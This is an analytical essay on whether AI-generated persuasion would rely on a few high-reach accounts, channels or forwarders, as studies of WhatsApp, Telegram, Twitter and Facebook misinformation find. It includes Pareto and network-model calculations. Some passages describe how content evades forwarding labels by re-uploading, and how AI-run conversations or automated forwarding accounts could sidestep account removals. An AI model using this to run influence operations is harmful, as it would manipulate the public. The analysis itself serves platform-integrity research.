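# Whether AI-generated persuasion would depend on a few high-reach channels, as forwarded misinformation does

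## How messages spread on messaging apps, and the inference in question

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram carry private conversation as well as news, campaign material and rumour that reach very large audiences. Much of that material spreads by forwarding, which means copying a received message into other chats, where people may forward it again. Researchers who count forwarded messages keep finding that a small share of accounts forwards far more than everyone else, and that a small share of channels supplies a large part of what people forward.

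That finding suggests that if a few accounts carry most of the misinformation (false or misleading content), a platform could act on those few and leave everybody else alone. Hoseini, Melo and colleagues (2024) drew this conclusion in *Characterizing Information Propagation in Fringe Communities on Telegram*. They studied about 9,000 public chats, found that 6% of the people posting in groups did 90% of the forwarding, and called for moderation aimed at individual users.

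Removing the few accounts that spread forwarded misinformation might also work against AI-generated persuasion, meaning messages that an AI model writes to change what people believe or do. An AI model can write a thousand versions of a message, but somebody still has to get them to readers. If the only way to do that is through the same few accounts, removing them should work about as well as it does now. Whether there are other ways depends a good deal on how the apps work.

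### Forwarding on WhatsApp

WhatsApp has more than 2.78 billion monthly users, over 500 million of them in India, according to *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2026). It encrypts messages end to end, so only the phones of the sender and the recipients can decode them. The company therefore cannot find a false story by searching for its text or follow a message along its whole path from group to group.

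People use WhatsApp in one-to-one chats and in groups, which were limited to 256 members in 2019 and 1,024 until last month. WhatsApp began raising the limit to 1,500 on 19 November 2026, a few accounts at a time, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out larger group chats with 1500 members* (2026). Polák (2026) noted the next day, in *WhatsApp zvyšuje limit skupinových chatov na 1 500 členov*, that the company had made no announcement and that its help pages still listed the limit as 1,024. A "community", which ties several groups together, also has an announcement group that holds up to 2,000 members.

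Most groups are private, and an administrator adds the members, who tend to be family, friends or colleagues. Anyone with the invitation link can join a public group. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) argues that public groups matter out of proportion to their number because most of their members are strangers to one another. A rumour in such a group can spread between circles of people who have no friends in common. The paper cites a Brazilian survey in which 58% of WhatsApp users belonged to a group with people they did not know.

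WhatsApp's forwarding rules are strict by the standards of social media. Since January 2019, users worldwide have been able to forward a message to at most five chats at once, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018, later updated). Each forwarded copy carries the label "Forwarded". Once a message has passed through a chain of five or more chats, the label changes to "Forwarded many times" with a double arrow, according to WhatsApp's *How to prevent the spread of misinformation*. Since April 2020, users have been able to forward such a message to only one chat at a time. The label shows that the sender did not write the message but does not identify who did.

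These rules apply only to the forward button. If someone saves a video to a phone and uploads it again, the app treats it as a new video. Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political WhatsApp groups in Brazil and found that 59% of the duplicates of content flagged as "forwarded many times" did not have the flag.

### Forwarding on Telegram

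Telegram allows far larger audiences. Its ordinary large groups hold up to 200,000 members, according to Telegram's *Channels, supergroups, gigagroups and basic groups*, and its channels have no upper limit. Only administrators post in a channel, so it is more like a broadcaster than a conversation. Every post can send a notification to each subscriber's phone, and anyone can read a public channel on the web without an account.

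Putting one message before a million people through WhatsApp groups would take at least 667 full groups under the new cap, with no person in two of them. Groups are rarely full, though. The median group had 104 members in the sample that Liu and colleagues collected from villages in Uttar Pradesh, India, and at that size it would take about 9,600 groups. On Telegram, one post to a channel with a million subscribers would be enough. So a powerful distributor on WhatsApp is likely to be a person or team in a great many groups, while on Telegram it can be a single channel.

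A message forwarded on Telegram also normally carries an identifier of the channel, group or user that first posted it, however many times people have forwarded it since. Hoseini and colleagues used these identifiers to build their dataset. Starting from 161 public chats connected to QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, they found 40,000 further sources and collected every public chat among them that they could open. WhatsApp copies carry no such identifier, so Liu and colleagues had to estimate the paths of messages from when copies appeared in different groups.

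The identifier does not always reveal a message's source. Users can stop forwarded copies of their messages from linking back to their account, and the owner of a group or channel can turn off forwarding altogether, as Telegram's *Protected Content, Delete by Date, Device Management and More* explains. More important here, channel posts are anonymous by default and subscribers cannot see who runs the channel, so a researcher or moderator can often trace a message to the channel where it started without learning who posted it.

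In the Telegram data, groups mostly forward messages that were first posted in channels. Hoseini and colleagues traced about 25 million forwarded messages to chats in their collection, and only 44,000 of them came from groups. Because they started from QAnon chats and followed the forwards outward, they warn that their results probably do not describe Telegram as a whole.

### Hub, superspreader, reach: an example

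Suppose a Telegram channel with 10,000 subscribers posts a false report that a town's tap water is poisoned, and 4,000 of the subscribers see it. One of them, Dana, forwards the post to 20 groups, as she does with most of what she reads there. Three other subscribers forward it to one group each. Fifty people in each of these 23 groups see the forwarded post.

The channel's post is the *seed*, the post from which the sharing starts. The seed and its 23 forwards make up a *cascade*. The channel is a *hub* because it has far more readers than most accounts. Dana is a *superspreader* because she made 20 of the 23 forwards (87%), whether or not anyone ever looked at the groups she forwarded it to.

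An *exposure* is one instance of a person seeing the message. The channel produced 4,000 exposures and the groups produced 1,150, for a total of 5,150. *Reach* is the number of different people who saw the message. If 350 of the group exposures were to people who had already seen it, reach was 4,800.

Now suppose that Telegram had removed Dana's account the day before. The cascade would have lost 87% of its forwards, but at most 1,000 of its 5,150 exposures, which is about 19%. Removing the channel would have prevented all of them, at least until its owner opened a new one. A figure for the share of forwards that a group of accounts makes can therefore badly overstate how much those accounts contribute to reach. (In other networks it could understate it, for instance if Dana's 20 groups had been huge.)

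Published figures do not always separate these quantities. Hoseini and colleagues use "reach" for the number of chats in which a message appears, which here would be 24. The view counter on a Telegram post comes closer to exposure. It includes views of forwarded copies and, according to Telegram's *Channels FAQ*, counts the same person again after about four days. *Junk News Distribution on Telegram* (2020), an Oxford data memo, counts views only for messages that were not forwards, to avoid counting the same views twice.

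### Four things that can be concentrated

"A few accounts are responsible for most of it" can mean at least four things, and each would call for a different response.

A small number of accounts may write most of the messages that get forwarded. Among the Telegram channels that Hoseini and colleagues studied, the top 5% wrote the originals of 40% of all forwarded messages.

A small number of people, like Dana, may do most of the forwarding. The 6% figure describes this kind of concentration. The Telegram paper's abstract mistakenly calls it inequality in "content creation", but these people were copying other people's messages into groups.

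**Who has a large audience.** A channel with a million subscribers may post once a month and forward nothing. It would not show up in either count above, but one of its posts could reach more people than everything Dana sends in a year.

A small group of readers may account for most exposure to misinformation. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter by Grinberg and colleagues, in which 1% of users encountered 80% of the false information. When exposure is this concentrated, a large number of exposures can mean that a small, eager audience is repeatedly seeing similar content.

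Different people can fill these roles. Fabrício Benevenuto, a Brazilian computer scientist and co-author of several of these studies, told the journalism institute Poynter (2019) that he thought WhatsApp misinformation in Brazil's election had two levels, with professionals making the material and groups of activists passing on whatever they received. The professionals' involvement was a guess, based partly on the dozens of memes that would appear the day after a candidate did something. If he was right, removing either group would have left the other in place to work with a replacement.

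### The inference, step by step

The argument for fighting AI-generated persuasion by removing a few distributors has four premises:

1. A few accounts do most of the forwarding, or supply most of what others forward.
2. Content needs those accounts in order to reach many people.
3. AI-made content travels by the same routes.
4. Whoever loses such an account cannot cheaply replace it.

Forwarding measurements are directly relevant only to premise 1. Even for that premise they are limited, because they come mostly from public chats, which researchers can join, while most WhatsApp conversation is private.

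Premise 2 is about what would happen if the accounts were gone, and counting who forwarded what cannot establish that. In the example, Dana was the busiest forwarder, but the story would have spread almost as far without her. The readers in her groups might have received it from somebody else an hour later. But if public groups connect circles that have no other link, as Melo and colleagues argued in 2019, some of the accounts active in them could matter more than their share of forwards suggests. Testing the premise requires either a model of the network or a case in which a platform removed the accounts.

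AI first makes a difference at premise 3. Forwarding is only one way for a message to arrive. When Melo and colleagues wrote in 2019, WhatsApp also had broadcast lists, which let a user send one message to as many as 256 contacts without forwarding. Outside the messaging apps, messages can arrive through advertisements, replies under other people's posts, and conversations with a chatbot. Human propagandists can use all of these routes too, holding the conversations themselves, but the time this takes has kept conversation a minor route for them. If AI lets an operation use such routes with little human time, the operation may have no distributor to remove.

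Premise 4, which concerns replacement, looks stronger for accounts with a large audience than for superspreaders. A channel's subscribers joined one by one, perhaps over years, and a new channel starts with none. An account that only forwards messages loses much less when it disappears, because a new account can rejoin the public groups through the same links. Software that could run many forwarding accounts at once would weaken the premise further for superspreaders.

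Human operators also get around removals and find other routes, but the remedy does not have to be perfect against human-written content for the comparison to make sense. The important question is whether premises 3 and 4 are less true of AI-made content than of human-written content, and by how much.

### Misinformation and persuasion

Nearly all the evidence on forwarding concerns misinformation, while the worry about AI concerns persuasion. A claim is misinformation if it is false or misleading, whether or not anyone believes it, but it persuades only if it changes someone's attitude. A false story can circulate for weeks among people who already agreed with it without persuading anyone. An entirely true message can also persuade many people through careful selection and framing.

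In Liu and colleagues' study, a professional fact-checker reviewed 2,019 pieces of content that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times, and labelled 401 as misinformation and, separately, 116 as propaganda. The harmful messages spread deeper and more broadly than the normal ones. These data show how messages moved between groups but do not measure what readers thought afterwards.

Content can also persuade people without being flagged as false, and this case matters more for AI. Liu and colleagues cite a study of vaccine content on Facebook by Allen, Watts and Rand (2024). Reports that implied vaccines were harmful, but that fact-checkers had not flagged, reached more people than flagged misinformation and made people significantly less willing to get vaccinated. A count of flagged falsehoods would have missed these reports, and a platform that removes accounts for spreading falsehoods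 would have had no grounds to act against the accounts that shared them, even if there were only a few.

This weakens the inference in two ways. Evidence that a few accounts spread most of the falsehoods does not establish that a few accounts spread most of the messages that change minds. And if most exposure to misinformation is among a small group of people who are already convinced, as the Twitter figure might suggest, removing distributors could prevent most of the exposure but very little of the persuasion. By contrast, an AI system that answers one undecided person's doubts in a private chat might change that person's mind with a single exposure and no forwards.

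## How concentrated forwarding and reach are

Studies of Telegram, WhatsApp, Twitter and Facebook all find that a small minority does most of the spreading. Their percentages are hard to compare because some are shares of everyone with an account, while others are shares of everyone who posts, everyone who forwards, or only the channels a researcher managed to collect. In one set of Twitter data, the same 2,107 people make up 0.3% or 17%, depending on which group they are compared with.

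### People who forward

Hoseini and colleagues collected 138.4 million messages from 7,669 Telegram channels and 1,355 groups, and reported that 6% of "the senders" did 90% of the forwarding in the groups. In those groups, 2.2 million accounts posted at least one message, but only 225,000 ever forwarded one. The 6% is therefore about 132,000 accounts if "senders" means everyone who posted, or about 13,500 if it means everyone who forwarded.

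Judging by the study's other numbers, the 6% almost certainly refers to forwarders. The groups contained 20.6 million forwarded messages. About 30% of the forwarders (67,500 accounts) forwarded a single message, and about 90% forwarded fewer than 100. If the busiest 132,000 accounts had done 90% of the forwarding, the other 93,000 forwarders would have sent the remaining 2.1 million messages. Since 67,500 of them sent one each, the other 25,500 would have averaged about 78, and each of the busiest 132,000 would have sent at least that many. But only about 22,500 accounts sent 100 or more, so about 110,000 accounts would have had to send between 78 and 99 each, an implausibly narrow range for so many people.

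Forwarding is therefore more concentrated than the headline figure suggests. About 0.6% of the accounts that posted in these groups did 90% of the forwarding, averaging about 1,370 messages each. They would be an even smaller share of all group members, but the researchers could see only the accounts that posted. Still, 13,500 accounts is a large number, about ten for every group in the collection, and the collection covers only one part of Telegram.

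The Twitter figure has the opposite problem, because it counts people who never shared a fake-news link. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered US voters on Twitter from August to November 2020. They counted tweets with links to fake-news sites, meaning sites that look like news outlets but lack their editorial processes. They found that 2,107 people, whom they call supersharers, posted 80% of these tweets. That is 0.3% of everyone in the panel. Another 10,464 people shared three or more of these links. Among people who shared at least three, supersharers make up 17% (2,107 of 12,571).

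Both percentages are correct. The 0.3% shows how rare supersharers are among voters on Twitter, and the 17% shows how unequal sharing is among people who shared fake news more than once or twice. It is fairly ordinary for about a fifth of people to do about 80% of something. Sharing of fake news was still more concentrated than sharing of other political news, where 11,199 panel members, or 1.7%, accounted for 80%.

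The supersharers seem to have been mostly people who retweeted a great deal by hand. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimate that at most 7% of them were automated. Retweets made up three quarters of the average supersharer's posts, and the timing of the posts was similar to that of other users.

On WhatsApp the inequality looks milder. Nobre, Ferreira and Almeida (2021), in *A Hierarchical Network-Oriented Analysis of User Participation in Misinformation Spread on WhatsApp*, analysed messages from 155 public political groups in Brazil during six weeks around the 2018 general election. Each week they found 405 to 771 texts, images and audio clips that matched claims fact-checkers had already found false, sent by 275 to 509 users. The ten most active users were 2% to 4% of those sharing misinformation each week but sent 8% to 26% of these messages.

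Part of the difference from Telegram may come from the time window. In a single week, a persistent sharer has little time to share many more false stories than someone who shares one and stops.

The groups that carried the most misinformation changed much less from week to week than the most active users did. Only one to four of the ten most active users in one week were still in the top ten the next. Each week, the quarter of groups with the most misinformation carried 71% to 84% of it, and 72% to 85% of those groups were in the top quarter again a week later. A list of the worst groups would therefore have stayed fairly accurate, but a platform that banned one week's top ten users would have missed most of the next week's.

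Some of that turnover must be chance, because the average user who shared misinformation sent fewer than two such messages a week, and a couple of extra messages can put someone on the list. Nobre and colleagues also identified users by phone number, so a person who changed numbers would look like one user leaving and another arriving.

They also looked for coordination by finding pairs of users who shared the same content far more often than their other habits would predict. Users in these pairs were 10% to 20% of all users who shared content in common with someone else, but they sent 32% to 53% of the misinformation. The rest came from users who showed no sign of coordination. In one week, a single cluster of 130 users sent 46% of the misinformation, into 54 groups. Nobre and colleagues expect the uncoordinated users to continue after any action against the coordinated ones, and recommend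 different measures for each.

### Where forwarded material starts

The top 5% of the Telegram channels in the collection wrote the originals of 40% of the forwarded messages. That is at most 383 channels, far fewer than 13,500 forwarders.

These shares also depend on the base used. The forwarded messages in the collection came from 454,980 sources, of which Hoseini and colleagues had collected only 7,894. The 383 channels are therefore 5% of the collected channels but less than 0.1% of all sources. The paper's wording implies that they supplied 40% of all 39.9 million forwarded messages. That would be 16 million, or nearly two thirds of the 25 million forwarded messages whose source was in the collection.

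The figures also depend on how the channels were collected. The researchers found channels by following forwards, and 96% of those they collected were the source of at least one forwarded message. Channels that nobody forwards from hardly appear, although Telegram presumably has a great many of them. A random sample would include more of them and make the top 5% look more dominant, but Telegram offers no way to draw one. Because the search began with QAnon chats, the top channels are probably the favourites of that movement and related ones.

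A more recent dataset shows how much the choice of channels can matter. *TeleTwin* (2026) simulates how Telegram channels discuss crises, and its developers calibrated it on 1.07 million real messages from 204 channels. They found most of the channels by following forwards, then added 28 more for balance. Those 28 supplied half of all the messages about Gaza and Iran, the dataset's main subject (109,068 of 215,722). Only 2.7% of their messages were forwards, compared with about 12% elsewhere. Without these 28 channels, the remaining ones would have looked more important than they were.

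About 48% of the forwards in *TeleTwin* came from channels inside the sample, compared with 63% in the QAnon-based collection. In both cases, a large share of the forwards came from sources the researchers had not collected.

Cascade sizes in this dataset were heavy-tailed. Cascades that reached at least four channels were 61% more common in a later crisis period than in an earlier one (550 against 342), while the number that reached at least two hardly changed. A figure from a quiet month may therefore understate how far the largest cascades spread in a crisis. Half of all forwards happened within about two hours and one in ten within about two minutes, so anyone who wants to stop a cascade by removing its source has to act fast or have removed the source beforehand.

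Sometimes a single channel is the source of a large share of forwards. *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026) includes an analysis of 41 channels that frequently carried the narratives under study. Of 3,016 forwards, 612 (20.3%) came from rian_ru, which belongs to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Seventeen channels forwarded from it, and it forwarded nothing from the others. Again the selection matters, because the analysis covers only channels with at least 50 labelled messages, at least 60% of which carried a narrative, and leaves out 57 others.

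All these counts rely on Telegram's identifier for the chat that first posted a message. *TeleScope* (2025), another Telegram dataset, says instead that Telegram reveals only a message's immediate source, so it rebuilds longer paths by tracing backwards from chat to chat. The app's behaviour fits the original-source description better, since a forward of a forward still shows the name of the first channel.

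If a channel with 300 subscribers posts a claim, a channel with 300,000 subscribers forwards it, and 50 groups then forward it from the larger channel, the data will show all 51 forwards under the small channel and none under the large one. So some of the top 383 channels may be there because a larger channel forwarded their posts, and that larger channel could be the one that matters for reach.

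Twitter's data have the same limitation, because they link every retweet to the original poster. In *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2022) used a 10% sample of public tweets from January to October 2020. In that sample, 448,103 users had posted 2.4 million tweets linking to sites on a fact-checkers' list of untrustworthy sources. The researchers ranked accounts by their record in January and February, then counted how many of the retweets from March to October were of each account's posts.

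The top ten accounts in the early ranking drew over 34% of those retweets. The top thousand, about 0.25% of the accounts active in the later period, drew between 73% and 78%. A ranking made with perfect knowledge of the later months would have raised these shares only to 38% and 81%, so the early ranking was close to the best possible. These originators were predictable eight months ahead, unlike the Brazilian WhatsApp users, whose ranking changed every week.

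The best predictors were simple measures. They included the number of retweets that an account's untrustworthy links had already earned and the account's h-index, a measure borrowed from academic publishing. An account with an h-index of 100 has posted at least 100 such links that each got at least 100 retweets. The number of followers was a much weaker predictor. Removing the ten accounts with the most followers took away almost none of the content, presumably because most very popular accounts have little interest in posting it.

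For the median superspreader identified using the h-index, only 7% of links went to untrustworthy sites, so suspending the account would have removed about 13 other links for every untrustworthy one.

Both studies describe Twitter in 2020. Since then it has become X and, as DeVerna and colleagues note, laid off much of its moderation staff. The studies' figures are evidence of how unequal sharing can become on an open network, but they may be quite different for X today.

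### WhatsApp cascades, and a method that cannot find hubs

In the largest study of private WhatsApp groups, Liu and colleagues asked 3,500 people in villages in Uttar Pradesh to donate messages from their groups. They received 5.16 million messages from 5,953 groups, sent between October 2023 and June 2024. Among messages with a recorded forwarding count, about three quarters had never been forwarded, and 1.5% had been forwarded at least five times.

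The sample covered about 1% of the people in each village, and the researchers assumed that it included about 2% of the groups that a message passed through. To estimate each message's full path, they first guessed which group had passed it to which, treating groups that received it soon after one another as more likely to be linked. They then fitted an idealised tree, in which a message starts in one group and spreads from each group to *b* others for *h* steps. They chose the breadth *b* and depth *h* for which such a tree, with 98% of its groups hidden at random, would look most like the fragments in the data.

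The table gives their average estimates. The last column follows from the other two, because a tree of this kind contains (b^(h+1) − 1)/(b − 1) groups in total.

| Type of message | Breadth *b* | Depth *h* | Groups in such a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 | about 990 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 | about 910 |
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | about 770 |
| Normal messages forwarded many times | 3.47 | 4.77 | about 530 |
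| Unlabelled messages | 2.85 | 4.50 | about 170 |

Liu and colleagues estimate that harmful viral content reaches almost five times as many users as normal content. The last column gives a similar ratio if "normal" means the unlabelled messages (770 for misinformation against 170). But the harmful messages were all chosen from content already marked as forwarded many times, so they were included because they had spread. It is fairer to compare them with normal messages that also had that mark, and then a misinformation cascade covers only about one and a half times as many groups.

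The method cannot show how much the spread depends on a few busy forwarders, because it gives every group in a tree the same number of branches. If a message goes from one group to four others, and from those four to 16 more, somebody in each of the four may have forwarded it to four groups, or one person in one of the four may have forwarded it to all 16. The method represents both cases as a tree with a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2. Removing one second-round forwarder would have kept the message from four groups in the first case and from 16 in the second.

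The validation does not show whether the method can find hubs, because the researchers tested it on simulated random networks in which no group has many more connections than the rest. The method's errors were below 6% on long cascades, but on short ones it overestimated depth by 17% to 25% and underestimated breadth by 9% to 13%. The real cascades were short, and misinformation and unlabelled messages differ in depth by only 8%, so I would put little weight on that difference. The 29% difference in breadth is more reliable.

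### Three sources and two million resharers

Researchers outside a social media company can usually count shares but not views. For *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) had both, because Meta supplied data on who had seen the posts. They studied 49 networks of Facebook and Instagram accounts that Meta had removed for hiding who was behind them. Thirteen were influence campaigns and 36 used politics to make money, usually by getting people to click through to a website. The data cover about 250 million US adults on Facebook and 160 million on Instagram, from late June 2020 to mid-February 2021.

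The networks reached at least 37 million people on Facebook and 3 million on Instagram. Three of the 49 networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, while eight of the networks on Facebook reached fewer than 1,000 people each. These are minimum figures because Meta identified the networks and the accounts in them, and may have missed some.

Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative organisation Turning Point USA, ran the influence campaign with the largest reach. Its accounts reached 1.3 million people directly, and reshares by Facebook users outside the operation reached 13 million. Allowing for overlap, the campaign reached 13.4 million people, about nine in ten of whom saw its posts only through those reshares.

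About 5.7% of the people who saw posts from any of the networks on Facebook reshared one, which is roughly 2.1 million people. These resharers were ordinary users, and there were too many of them to remove. The important sources were few, and removing the top three before they began would have spared most of the audience. Appel and colleagues conclude that acting against the networks alone may not be enough, and that platforms should also look at why people reshare such posts.

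A few hundred popular pages among the two million could still have produced most of the indirect views, which would make the dependence on distributors much more like that on Telegram. Appel and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had targeted accounts with many followers, or whether some kinds of resharer did more than others to spread the posts.

Some networks also reached many people without resharing. One money-making network reached 2.2 million Facebook users directly, and one influence campaign reached 2.8 million people directly on Instagram, where resharing works differently. Only 12 of the 49 networks bought ads, which accounted for just 1.5% of the people reached on Facebook. A group in Kosovo, which ran one of the three largest networks, used six fake accounts and a comedy page it had taken over. Taking over a page brings its existing followers, which avoids the slow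 work of building an audience.

The audience was concentrated too. The top 1% of active users accounted for 55% of the views on Facebook and 96% on Instagram. These two figures are less comparable than they seem, because only 15% of Facebook users and under 2% of Instagram users saw anything from the networks. The top 1% is therefore about 7% of the people who saw anything on Facebook, but more than half of them on Instagram. On Facebook, this 7% averaged about 38 posts each over the eight months, and the other viewers averaged two or three.

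The study does not establish whether this content changed people's minds. Among survey participants who saw any of it in the weeks before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook. Appel and colleagues could examine possible effects for only two networks, both run for profit, because too few participants had seen posts from the others. There is no estimate for Rally Forge, which had 13.4 million viewers. People who had seen posts from the two for-profit networks were worse at telling true claims from false ones and clicked on more partisan news, but most of that difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' prior characteristics. They warn against reading this as evidence of an effect or of no effect, since people who already distrusted the media were probably more likely to come across the posts.

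### What the Pareto formula can and cannot add

The usual mathematical description of this kind of inequality is the *Pareto distribution*, in which the share of accounts with more than *x* forwards is (m/x)^a, where *m* is the smallest number of forwards an account can have. The *tail exponent* *a* sets how quickly accounts become rarer as *x* grows. A smaller *a* means more inequality.

From this one can work out how much the busiest accounts contribute. If *p* is the fraction of accounts at the top, then

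**top share = p^(1 − 1/a)**

as long as *a* is greater than 1. To see why, note that the least busy account in the top fraction *p* has m·p^(−1/a) forwards. In a Pareto distribution, the accounts above any value *x* hold (m/x)^(a−1) of the total. Putting the first expression in place of *x* gives p^((a−1)/a), which is the formula above.

Rearranging the formula gives *a* from a known top share: a = 1/(1 − ln(share)/ln(p)). Among the Telegram forwarders, 6% do 90% of the forwarding, so ln(0.90)/ln(0.06) is 0.037 and *a* is 1/0.963, or about 1.04. Among the channels, 5% supply 40%, so ln(0.40)/ln(0.05) is 0.306 and *a* is about 1.44. On these numbers, forwarding is much more unequal than supplying.

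The choice of base changes the answer, though. In the table, each pair of rows describes the same behaviour in the same data.

| Study | Who counts | Top fraction | Share | Implied *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoseini and colleagues, forwarding | accounts that forwarded | 6% | 90% | 1.04 |
| | accounts that posted | 0.6% | 90% | 1.02 |
| Hoseini and colleagues, supply | collected channels | 5% | 40% | 1.44 |
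| | all sources of forwards | 0.08% | 40% | 1.15 |
| Baribi-Bartov and colleagues, sharing | whole panel | 0.3% | 80% | 1.04 |
| | members who shared three or more links | 17% | 80% | 1.14 |
| Appel and colleagues, Facebook views | active users | 1% | 55% | 1.15 |
| | users who saw any | 7% | 55% | 1.29 |

A single point also cannot establish that the distribution follows a power law, the family of curves that includes the Pareto. Some value of *a* will fit any single point, whatever the real distribution, so the fit at *a* = 1.04 is no evidence that the formula is right. Other heavy-tailed curves pass through the same point and differ greatly elsewhere.

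In the Telegram data, about 70% of forwarders forwarded more than one message, and about 10% forwarded 100 or more. With *a* at 1.04 and a minimum of one message, the Pareto formula predicts 49% and 0.8%. An *a* of about 0.5 fits both points, but the formula for top shares doesn't work when *a* is below 1, because the total is then infinite. Since people can forward only so many messages, we can cut the curve off at about 8,400 forwards per account. This gives the right average (91 per forwarder), and the busiest 6% then do about 85% of the forwarding, reasonably close to the reported 90%.

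This affects how much forwarding would stop if a handful of accounts were removed. With *a* at 1.04, the ten busiest of the 225,000 forwarders would have sent 69% of all forwarded messages, or an average of 1.4 million each. But the very active users that Hoseini and colleagues describe forwarded several thousand each. Ten accounts with 10,000 forwards each would have sent 0.5% of the total.

Among the Twitter originators, the top 1,000 accounts under the perfect-knowledge ranking drew 81% of the retweets. A Pareto curve through that point predicts that the top ten drew 69%, but their measured share was 38%. The formula overshoots again, though 38% is still a lot for ten accounts.

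Forwarding is probably less concentrated than reach because each forward takes effort. Someone has to act a thousand times to forward a thousand messages, but a pundit can write one post that thousands of others retweet. A platform might therefore reduce the spread of misinformation by removing ten sources, but removing ten forwarders would have almost no effect. Software that forwards automatically could remove this human limit, and forwarding might then become more concentrated, closer to the pattern for reach.

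### Busy accounts and necessary accounts

None of these figures measures how much people would stop seeing if the busiest accounts disappeared. The Twitter panel comes closest. Its 2,107 supersharers posted 80% of the fake-news links, but they supplied only 24% of the fake news that their average follower could see from all the accounts that person followed. Removing the supersharers would have left 11% of their followers with no fake news from the accounts they followed. Only about 5% of the panel followed a supersharer.

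A reduction of a quarter is still large for 2,107 accounts, and Baribi-Bartov and colleagues argue that measures aimed at supersharers could be highly effective. The real reduction might be larger, since some of the remaining posts may have come from people who picked up the link from a supersharer, or smaller, if followers replaced the lost accounts with similar ones. The data don't show which of these matters more, but expecting an 80% reduction would be a mistake.

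On Telegram, busy accounts can also have few readers. Höldrich and Lasser (2026) found that the top 10% of the conspiracy-related chats they studied accounted for 94% of all forwarded content, a concentration much like that among the QAnon-linked forwarders. But these chats had few connections to one another and forwarded mostly to groups with little traffic. Removing them would eliminate nearly all the forwarding but might hardly change what most people read.

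Herasimenka, Bright and colleagues (2022), in *Misinformation and professional news on largely unmoderated platforms*, found a similar gap between sharing and viewing. They examined about 200,000 posts in public Telegram channels from October 2018 to September 2019, each linking either to one of 94 misleading sites or to one of 14 news outlets that Americans trusted. The odds that another channel would share a post were about four times as high if it linked to a misleading site. But those posts got 14% fewer views than posts linking to professional news, after adjusting for subscribers and shares, and they appeared in 435 channels, compared with 1,258 for professional news. Herasimenka and colleagues conclude that the audience for misinformation on Telegram was a small, active community. Share counts alone would have made that audience look larger than the audience for professional news.

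When DeVerna and colleagues "remove" a Twitter account, they subtract the retweets of its posts from the total. This assumes that everybody who retweeted the account would otherwise have retweeted nothing, but some of them would surely have found another account with the same story. Simulations that delete Telegram channels from a map of who forwards to whom can also show which groups would lose every path to a message. The same kind of simulation would be needed before reading much into how concentrated the sharing of AI-made content is.

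## What removing hubs does in network models

In a network model, a researcher can delete the busiest accounts, or hubs, and simulate a message again to see how much less it spreads. Most such models come from the study of epidemics, and they differ mainly in how many exposures it takes before a person passes something on. In *simple contagion*, one exposure can be enough, as with a virus, while in *complex contagion* a person acts only after several contacts have. Removing hubs is very effective against simple contagion but can make complex contagion spread further.

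### How R depends on hubs

In simple contagion, a cascade can grow large only if each share causes more than one further share on average. That average is the reproduction number, R. For a network of accounts joined by links,

**R = T × (mean of k² − mean of k) / (mean of k)**

where *k* is the number of links an account has and *T* is the chance that a share passes along a link, meaning that the person at the other end shares the message too. The formula comes from epidemiology. Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, showed that a large epidemic becomes possible once T exceeds (mean of k) / (mean of k² − mean of k), which is the value that makes R equal to 1.

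The square is there because a hub is both more likely to receive a message and able to pass it to more accounts. If we follow a random link to the account at its end, we are 50 times as likely to arrive at a given account with 200 links as at one with 4. The message can then leave along every link except the one it came in on, which is 199 links for the hub and 3 for the ordinary account. Each account's contribution to R is therefore proportional to k × (k − 1), where k is its number of links. That is 39,800 for the hub and 12 for the ordinary account.

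### A worked example

In a hypothetical, very large network with random links, 990 of every 1,000 accounts have 4 links and the other 10 have 200. T is 0.05.

- The mean of k is (990 × 4 + 10 × 200) / 1,000 = 5.96.
- The mean of k² is (990 × 16 + 10 × 40,000) / 1,000 = 415.84.
- R is 0.05 × (415.84 − 5.96) / 5.96 = 0.05 × 68.8, or about 3.4.

Removing the 10 hubs in every 1,000 accounts also removes every link to them. The other accounts had 4 links each, and the hubs had 2,000 of the 5,960 link ends, so each of an ordinary account's links had a 33.6% chance of leading to a hub. Before the removal, an ordinary account that received the message had 3 other links to pass it along. Afterward it has 3 × 0.664 = 1.99 on average, so R is 0.05 × 1.99, or about 0.1.

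If we remove 10 accounts in every 1,000 at random instead, we lose about 1% of the hubs and 1% of the links. R falls from 3.44 to 3.40.

Newman's method also gives how often cascades take off and how large they get. With the hubs in place, a message that starts at an ordinary account takes off about 7% of the time, and one that starts at a hub takes off 97% of the time. About 8% of accounts share a message that takes off, and about 84% see it. Without the hubs, a message gets 0.15 further shares on average and about three people see it, so a sender would have to start a great many cascades to reach a large audience.

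A message also has to be more shareable to keep spreading once the hubs are removed. R is above 1 whenever T is above about 0.015 with the hubs, but T would have to be above 0.5 without them.

### Attacks on the internet, and vaccination

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two computer-generated networks of 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. The other was heavy-tailed, meaning a few nodes had far more links than the rest. Deleting a random 5% of the heavy-tailed network's nodes left the average distance between the others unchanged, while deleting the best-connected 5% doubled it. Deleting about 18% of the nodes, best-connected first, broke the network into small pieces. A map of the real internet broke apart after about 3% were deleted in the same order.

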